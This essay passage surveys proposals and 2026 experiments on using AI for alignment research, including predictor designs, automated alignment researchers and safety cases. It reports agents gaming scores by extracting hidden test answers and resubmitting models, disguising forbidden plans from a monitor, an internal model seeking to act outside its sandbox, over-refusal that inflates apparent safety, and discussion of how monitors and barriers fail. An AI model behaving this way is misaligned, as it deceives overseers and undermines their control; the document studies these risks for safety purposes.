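The Predictor's training never rewards a prediction for what it causes. Developers fix the dataset beforehand, and they are not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after release. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training, and they call a Predictor with no stake in the outcome "disinterested". RLHF can reward a model for agreeing with the user, but the Predictor's training score for giving "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a probability of 1% is the same whether or not the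 user would like that answer.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating their publication as an event in the world. For example, it could predict that publishing a pessimistic forecast about a bank would cause a bank run. Like a search engine, it could score highly on MEG for being accurate, but nothing in its training should teach it to skew a forecast to save or ruin the bank.

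Training is imperfect, though, and might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The design therefore includes a guardrail, a program that asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A dangerous Predictor is one that would still raise the risk too far, which means that it must underestimate the harm again and again. Bengio and colleagues prove that

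P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and its result depends almost entirely on *R* and *C* being small. To show why *R* might be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the chance of making all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors often share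 a cause. A Predictor that underrates one kind of psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors together, and if they always occurred together, the chance would be one in 100.

*C* should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could concentrate on them only if being dangerous were accidentally linked to something that training does respond to. This argument is plausible, but nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would show that *R* is too large, but failing to find them would not prove that *R* is small.

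The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the starting beliefs to steer the result. It further assumes that even a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over a long series of answers, although many small increases in risk can add up. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The paper states what the labelling program must do but doesn't provide one, and it rules out starting from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch. The paper leaves testing for future work. Scientist AI is so far a design with a conditional proof, without evidence that such a system would be good at research.

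### A predictor in a loop

Research also requires experiments, and a predictor does not run any. Suppose a team has two possible fixes for sycophancy, and the Predictor gives the first a 50% chance of working and the second 95%. A short program can calculate how much the team should expect to learn from testing each one:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If the test gives a clear yes or no, this comes to 1 bit for the first fix and about 0.29 bits for the second. The program tests the first fix, adds the result to the Predictor's input and queries the Predictor again. The Predictor still has no goal, but the system as a whole chooses actions for their expected results, which makes it a goal-directed agent by the definition used here.

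Bengio and colleagues accept that a system may need to act, but argue that the part that acts can be separate from the part that has to stay honest. The program that chooses experiments, which they call the scaffold, should follow explicit rules that people can inspect. It may use search engines and other tools to improve the answer to the current question, but the Predictor should receive the results only as further information. Nobody may use them to train the Predictor to bring about particular outcomes. If a learned component selects the tools, it should be judged by how much it improves predictions, not by its effects on the world.

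This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals. In the example, the goal is one line of code that anybody can read, and the team can change it without retraining anything. But in an ordinary language-model agent, the same network predicts results and picks actions, and its goals are somewhere in its weights.

It is a weaker answer to the worry about goals in general, because an explicit goal can still be a bad one. A scaffold that compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the best forecast is also subject to the optimizer's curse, so it will tend to pick plans whose benefits the Predictor overestimates or whose harms it underestimates. The paper places the safety of agents built on the Predictor outside its scope, so its guarantee does not cover the system that a research team would most want to use.

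A scaffold can choose between two experiments with one line of code, but proposing a worthwhile new one is harder and may need a trained network. If that network learns from which proposals worked out, then another part of the system is being trained by results. The paper's rule about better prediction limits what such a network may aim for, but whether a network trained under that rule would propose good research is an empirical question.

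### Predicting what a researcher would write

Another way to get research out of a predictor is to have it forecast the research. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of whatever text ends up in its training data. A prompt then works as evidence about the world. Given the top of an Alignment Forum page from 2050, the model should infer what kind of world would contain that page and continue the text to match.

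They avoid using the model to choose plans, because a planner that maximizes the number of happy people on camera may choose an action that only makes people look happy on camera. Asking for a document seems safer, but it is hard to ask for the right one. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a fair guess at what such an article would contain. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the output claimed to give a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of how such a report would sound.

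Several of the problems Hubinger and colleagues list concern how the model interprets the prompt. A model that has never seen text from the future may treat a page dated 2050 as fiction written today. An older version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, though it might accept the same article again if the date was 2100. A model could also treat "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" as an April Fools' joke, or recognise the text as a prompt and predict a longer prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect that developers can deal with most of these problems, for example by attaching genuine dates and web addresses to all training texts.

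Their biggest worry is that the predicted author may be an AI. GPT-3.5 ended one article on the future of AI with a statement that an AI had written it. The better the requested work, the more likely an AI author becomes. In 1990, for example, an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional human players, but in 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose the model thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will publish a convincing full solution to alignment next year, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that a deceptive AI will publish one to manipulate its readers. Then, given that such a document exists, the probability that the deceptive AI wrote it is

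0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0001) ≈ 83%

The model would then probably produce its best guess at a manipulative document, even without having the goal of manipulating anyone. If the request were for an ordinary good paper, the same deceptive AI would hardly affect the prediction, because people publish such papers all the time. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this makes the method safest in worlds that were going to be safe anyway. They propose asking for the work of humans in a world without advanced AI, and keeping to tasks at most slightly beyond human ability.

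Someone who accepts the argument from usefulness will object that the goals are still present inside the prediction. To forecast what a good researcher would do about a new obstacle, the model has to work out which actions would get past it. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this. They expect that a pure predictor would never seize computing power to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. They reply that a careful prompt determines whose goals appear in the prediction, and that a human researcher is a fairly safe choice to imitate.

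Another limitation is that predicting a paper doesn't run its experiments. If a language model predicts a paper reporting that a fix for sycophancy worked, the reported numbers are guesses, because nobody has trained the model the paper describes. The method suits conceptual work better, because the reasoning is on the page, but nobody can run a test to check whether the prediction is good.

The two kinds of predictor also differ in what they copy. Hubinger and colleagues want an accurate imitation of human authors, while Bengio and colleagues regard imitation as one way models pick up human drives such as self-preservation. It is also unclear how many current models are predictors in the required sense. Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure in 2023 whether a model still counts as one after RLHF.

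### What remains disputed

The argument from usefulness shows that something in a research project has to choose actions by their expected results, but not that the language model has to do it. A researcher can make the choice, as Demski prefers, or a program that people wrote can make it, as in Scientist AI. The staged proposal's premise that help beyond the first stage requires a system with goals is therefore too strong. It is much more plausible if "help" means running whole projects with little human time.

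People who agree on this much can still disagree about whether the alternatives are good enough. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* concludes that keeping a person in the loop would dramatically slow hard research. Demski would accept slower work to keep people in charge of it. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid the trade-off but acknowledge the objection that agents would outcompete a system like theirs.

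They can also disagree about how dangerous it is to give a system as much goal-directedness as research needs. The essay is about years of work with many chances to do something irreversible. An agent with one processor and 48 hours needs far less foresight, so a result that holds for years of work may not hold for that agent.

Researchers could help show whether useful research requires a system with goals by trying the same alignment problem, on the same fixed budget, with a collaborator, with a predictor and a simple scaffold, and with an agent that sets its own direction. They would count the hours that people spend in each case. The alignment experiments of 2026 mainly tested the third kind of system, using agents that chose what to try next.

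## Experiments with agents that do alignment research

Anthropic published two large experiments of this kind, in April and August 2026. In both, people chose the problem, agents running on Claude decided what to try, and a program calculated the score. A group led by Princeton University gave a similar agent research questions that no program could score, and that agent did far worse.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

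People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of that problem. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. A stronger model then trains on those labels. If it copies the mistakes, it ends up no better than the weak model, so researchers look for training methods that let it do better.

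Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

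*W* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and *C* is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 4.6/20 = 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 19.4/20 = 0.97.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

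The comparison favors the agents in two ways. First, the researchers only tuned existing methods, and if they worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. Second, the agents could submit predictions for the test questions without limit, receiving a PGR each time. They never received the correct answers, but they could keep whatever raised the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, data for choosing between methods. The 0.97 PGR is therefore subject to the optimizer's curse.

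### How the April agents worked

Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. When all nine started without suggestions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

In development runs, Wen and colleagues gave agents detailed instructions to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test and then train in full, in that order. Agents without a set sequence did better because they could check a doubtful assumption with a small test before starting a full training run. This weakly supports the claim that research requires something to choose each step in light of the last one. However, nobody repeated the comparison at full scale, and it doesn't show that a person could not have made those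 choices.

One of the agents' methods estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine each of the teacher's labels with the strong model's first guess. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its improved predictions help to correct the labels again. The cycle then repeats once more. This method had a PGR of 0.78.

Tasks for which the agents did not develop their methods are a better test of those methods. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on two such tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether pieces of code were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it about doubled the human figure. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.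 It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

The method that corrects the teacher's labels nearly closed the gap between two small models, but it has not yet shown any benefit in a large one. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They tried only one way of extracting the model's first guesses, which may explain the failure. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full report describes it only as one of the best.

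The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answers. Others retrained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Agents also extracted hidden test answers from the scoring server, or worked out the answers to coding questions without using the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries.

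Mathematics and coding were so easy to game that the researchers had the agents develop their methods on chat preferences and used mathematics and coding only to test the finished methods. The choice was sensible, but it also shows how much human work went into finding a problem on which a good score reflected a good method.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study covered ten problems instead of one. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. Besides sycophancy, they included deception, hallucination, social bias, power seeking and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. For each failure, they picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

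After the four librarian agents had written their survey, five automated alignment researchers (AARs) running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel until their scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed. In each cycle, an AAR read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, ranked a few possible methods and wrote up the one it ranked highest. After a monitoring model had approved the code and the half-hour training run had finished, the AAR posted the score and the code to a forum where the other four could build on them.

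The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. The AARs knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes 0.3/0.6 = 50% of the gap between the baseline and 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 50%, 40% and 5% of the gap gets about 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 32%. A method that leaves any benchmark score at or below the baseline gets zero.

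The geometric mean makes it hard to win by doing very well on just one benchmark. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but only 26% overall, which implies it closed less than 10% on the third.

Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection using a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. The team had found a way to improve results on one benchmark without making the model much better at resisting hidden instructions.

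### Held-out benchmarks and audits

With the full set of benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the AARs never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these were harder tests than others. For sycophancy, the held-out benchmark was a new dataset in which the user pushes back over several turns. For power seeking, it was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the AARs were already using.

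Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario to provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The audits are a cleaner test than the held-out benchmarks, because the researchers had already used those benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

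The improvements in the audits were sometimes modest. On deception, the AARs closed 82% of the benchmark gap in one run, but the winning method lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a model that scores 5.7 still deceives people under pressure. The two results are not directly comparable, because the auditor looks for the worst case and an audit is supposed to be harsher than a benchmark.

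Chen and colleagues audited methods from several places in the rankings for deception and prompt injection. For deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, about the same as the winner's 5.7. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method gained 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. They audited only four methods per failure, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the improvement at the top of the rankings may not have made the models safer.

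The methods also had to preserve the model's general ability. A check tested every trained model on college-level questions, school mathematics and following precise instructions. It rejected a method only when the drop was clearly larger than chance. Because each test had 200 to 300 questions, a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In the reward-hacking run, the mathematics score fell by 10 points. The check rules out a collapse in ability, but a developer would probably not accept a 10-point loss in a product.

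### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the AARs' methods.

The AARs beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the AARs needed 8.6 hours on average.

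The AARs repeatedly checked their scores, worked out what had gone wrong and tried again, which the people could not do. The AARs' result is also the best of about 150 methods, so it is biased upwards. Chen and colleagues make both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, AARs search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. An AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

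A caption in Anthropic's summary can give an exaggerated impression of the AARs' lead over human researchers. According to the caption, the AARs closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is an average over six human proposals. The AARs' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both had the same central idea, to train the model to answer a question under pressure as it would answer the plain version. The human proposal was the one that cited the experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The AARs' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything.

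In another experiment, 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 that started without one. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), giving five AARs five different human ideas broadened the search at first, but the AARs converged again within about 20 methods. Chen and colleagues conclude that current AARs may not need an experienced researcher to set their direction. This conclusion applies to problems where people have already chosen the failure, the model and the tests, and those choices are a large part of setting a direction.

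### What the literature contributed

The AARs mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on earlier work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Two extra AARs could only train methods that a judge model rated as surprising. Their best methods matched or beat the earlier results on the benchmarks. In the audits, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

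The librarians' survey is an example of the first stage of the staged proposal being used within the second. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed and compared the best scores after 150 methods.

| Internet access | Literature survey | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | Yes, written beforehand | Yes | 29.4% |
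| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

Of the two teams without internet access, the one with the survey scored almost nine points higher (29.4% against 20.7%). But it also beat the team that had everything, and there is no obvious reason why internet access should hurt. Each row in the table is a single run, and when the researchers repeated a condition, the results differed by more than the gaps between rows, so this experiment can't show whether the survey helped, though it may well have.

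A related experiment does suggest that the choice of method matters a lot. AARs that could use only ordinary fine-tuning, on any data they chose, closed at most 4.5% of the sycophancy gap. A team that could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a teacher made from the model itself closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, the AARs closed 26.4%. Training on a teacher's word probabilities belongs to the same family of techniques as the recipe that an AAR added to the survey. These were single runs too, but the differences are much larger. If they hold up, a system that reads the literature well could help most by drawing attention to the right kind of technique.

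### Larger models and Claude Opus 4.8

The main runs dealt with one failure at a time, and a fix for one could make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore gave two teams of twelve AARs a week each to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, with eight graphics processors per AAR. One team worked on a 32-billion-parameter model and the other on a 72-billion-parameter model. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger.

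Fixing one behaviour rarely did much damage to another, but it did conflict with helpfulness, because a model that refuses more requests easily looks safer. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed because the model refused too many harmless requests. The submission with the highest combined score, 48, was rejected, and the best one that passed scored 21.6. Without the check on refusals, the week's work would have produced a model that looked far safer but was less useful.

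Anthropic's researchers also tried the method on one of the company's own models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on it for about 60 hours and could write training data but not invent new training methods. After more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap on the audit, with about 2,400 training examples. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%.

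This result is the closest to what companies would want from automated alignment research, but it should be read with some caution. Claude Sonnet 5 selected its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. The early version already had some alignment-relevant training, so the AI did not start from nothing. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training must address many problems besides these ten. The study did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

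The experiment was meant to imitate a weaker AI aligning a stronger one, but the student, Claude Opus 4.8, was barely more capable than the teacher, Claude Sonnet 5. They score 158 and 156 on the index of general capability the researchers used. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if the gap were much larger.

A preprint of the study uses narrower wording than the version on Anthropic's website, which fits the evidence better. The website version claims that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures". The preprint's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The preprint also describes the human ideas as "one-shot" and adds that the Claude Opus 4.8 result does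 not directly apply to overall alignment.

### Cheating in the August study

After each run, another model read the AARs' records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an AAR resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that got a lucky score, ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

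The experiment's design probably helped. The April agents submitted predictions, which let some of them extract test answers from the score. The August AARs had to submit a trained model, and the operating system prevented them from reading the held-out data.

The true share of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, because that figure includes only what the monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, since Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that their AARs were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that tried harder might tamper with the evaluation itself.

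### Open-ended questions

The agents in both studies could try something, get a score and try again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that much AI research offers no such score. A researcher has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when to start over. They count the April study among the experiments on narrow tasks that a program can check.

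Their alternative, which they call a shadow evaluation, used the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote it then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. Because the papers were not public, the agent couldn't look up or remember the findings.

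One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a tabular-data model was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the AARs did in August. Each had six days, $3,000 for running Claude, further credit for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web.

The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers had to fix one software bug, gave the agents an extra day (included in the six days) and asked for a more readable draft.

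The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution and the dense writing.

The agents' main problem was poor judgment. The agent on the persona question had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after five hours, when the first one showed some promise. The agent on the data question tried a few signals from inside the model, which didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget for running Claude unspent.

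The agents had access to criticism but made poor use of it. An AI reviewer had told the agent working on the data question that six failed signals did not prove the general claim. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not change their approach. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both papers.

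Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence went against and supplied code to reproduce their results. An agent can therefore be honest about its experiments and still fail to answer the research question.

The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, had nearly all the same problems, so the failures do not seem specific to Claude or to one program. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

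The August study is still a useful comparison because it used the same underlying model. The AARs didn't need good judgment about any single idea, since they tried about 150 and could use the benchmarks to find the ones that worked. After the April study, Anthropic suggested that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste". An agent with an open-ended question can't do this, because it has no way to tell which of 150 answers is the good one. This problem is worse for fuzzy tasks, where even experts may disagree about what counts as success.

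### What the companies report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have also described how much AI contributes to their own work. These self-reported figures cover AI research in general, not only alignment research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents. It does not mean that the agents can replace three researchers for every one employed, since an agent may run for hours without producing anything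 useful.

In the same report, an AI classifier judged which tasks agents had completed successfully. Among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. This is broadly the same division of labour as in the August study. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause.

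Anthropic's figures from June point to a different limit, human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how reviewing Claude's code has become the bottleneck inside the company. Reliance on human input also limited the collaborator that waits for a researcher's decisions.

### How tightly people limited the August system

The main August runs imposed most of the limits that make a goal weak.

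| Limit | In the main August runs |
|---|---|
| Subject | One alignment failure in one small model |
| Horizon | Up to 48 hours |
| Resources | One graphics processor and about 30 minutes of training per method |
| Permitted means | Almost any training technique, but no benchmark data and no larger model to generate training data |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 48 hours, or earlier if scores level off |
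| No memory between runs | Not imposed between methods: AARs kept memory files and shared a forum |

Some of these limits did not depend on the AARs' cooperation. The evaluator scored a method only if the monitor had approved its exact code, and file permissions protected the held-out data. The rule against disguising a forbidden plan, however, could be enforced only if a monitor detected the disguise.

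Internet access was the least restricted part of the setup, since an AAR could search the web before every proposal. In the sycophancy experiment, no loss in performance was detected when a team worked offline with a survey written beforehand. If larger experiments confirm this, developers could have the librarians search first and then cut off the AARs' internet access.

The AARs tried hard to raise their scores within the limits. They resubmitted the same model in case it scored higher by chance, as one would expect from a system that is optimizing its score and has no better way left to improve it. The researchers also loosened the limits as the work moved closer to real use. The teams on the two larger models each had a week, twelve AARs and 96 GPUs. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers let one AI system write training data for a slightly more capable one.

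## When such a system is safe to run

Loosening a limit on a research agent is reasonable only if someone can show that the risk will stay acceptable. The fourth premise of the staged proposal is that people can show this. What they have to show depends on the task, because the same model can be safe for one task and dangerous for another.

### What the judgement has to specify

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a system as "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk. A complete statement of this specifies the task, the system's access, the harm, the level of risk and who judges it. For the agent working on sycophancy, the statement might be that a review group with no stake in the experiment judges that using one offline graphics processor to train small models to resist pressure has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per run of damaging any computer outside the sandbox.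 If any of these parts changes, the statement needs new evidence.

Whether a system counts as safe to run depends heavily on which harms are considered. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. An agent that publishes a company's private code falls far below that threshold, but few research teams would want to run it. The part of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* that is more relevant to a research agent covers some uses inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around the people overseeing it.

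The level of risk also needs to be stated over a period of time. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per run, a company that makes 10,000 independent runs a year has nearly a 10% chance of at least one such incident in that year.

### Added risk

A system can be far from harmless and still add little risk. Added risk is the difference that one particular use makes:

added risk = P(harm with the use) − P(harm without it)

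In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski's point about widely used models is that a few more users add little to the existing risk. If a model has 100 million conversations a day and an alignment team adds 1,000 similar ones, the total rises by 0.001%.

The argument works only while researchers' conversations with the model are similar to other customers'. A team that connects a released model to graphics processors and lets it run for two days is doing something most customers never do, so those customers' experience provides little reassurance. A thousand teams that each add a little risk may also add a lot in total. Demski wants researchers to use the technology "without placing it in the driver's seat".

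An unreleased model has no existing risk from public use to serve as a baseline. The research team's runs are most of its contact with the world, so nearly all the risk is added risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides evidence against assuming that a new model adds little risk because it is only slightly better than one already in wide use. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox. A new internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour.

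Demski's point is therefore a good defence of using a released chatbot for literature search. It does not apply to a company that wants its newest model to do alignment research before anyone else has used it.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases to justify running dangerous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

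A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the claim is that the sycophancy agent will not send anything out of its sandbox. The evidence is that a red team (people or models assigned to break the safeguards) tried for 200 hours and failed. The argument is that the red team was at least as capable as the agent and attacked the same sandbox. If the team later finds that it tested an older version of the sandbox, the evidence is still true but no longer supports the claim.

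Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real, large-scale example. It divides the risk from misaligned models into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without Anthropic noticing. Others concern how far the company's safeguards would limit the damage. These correspond to three kinds of argument a developer can make, about a system's abilities, its tendencies and its surroundings.

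### Ability, control and tendencies

The simplest argument that such a system is safe to run is that it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence comes from capability tests in which researchers use good tools, extra training and many attempts to get the system's best performance. Without that effort, a poor result may only mean that the testers gave up early.

For research agents, this argument weakens quickly, because the job needs many of the abilities that make an agent dangerous, such as finding faults in code and working for hours without help. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument in cybersecurity, as there was preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.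 A model could also hide an ability during testing. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, but acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

A developer can instead argue that restricted access and oversight would prevent serious harm. Evidence for this can come from red-team attacks on the barriers and from tests in which researchers stage violations and count how many the monitor catches. The argument is harder to make for a persistent model. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts, a model that gives up after one attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, but a model that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance. If a monitor notices the first blocked attempt and stops the run, the chance falls back to about 1%.

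That defence fails when a model can find weaknesses that the red team cannot, or when nobody can follow what it is doing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

The remaining argument is that the system could cause harm but very probably won't, because it lacks the tendency to. The evidence includes how developers trained it, how it behaves in audits and in use, and what researchers find when they inspect its internal activity. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims of this kind that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, will examine at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be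 detectable.

It takes many test runs to show that a system rarely fails. If a system completes *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three thousand clean runs support a rate below 1 in 1,000. To support the 1 in 100,000 in the example above, the team would need 300,000 clean runs that resemble real use.

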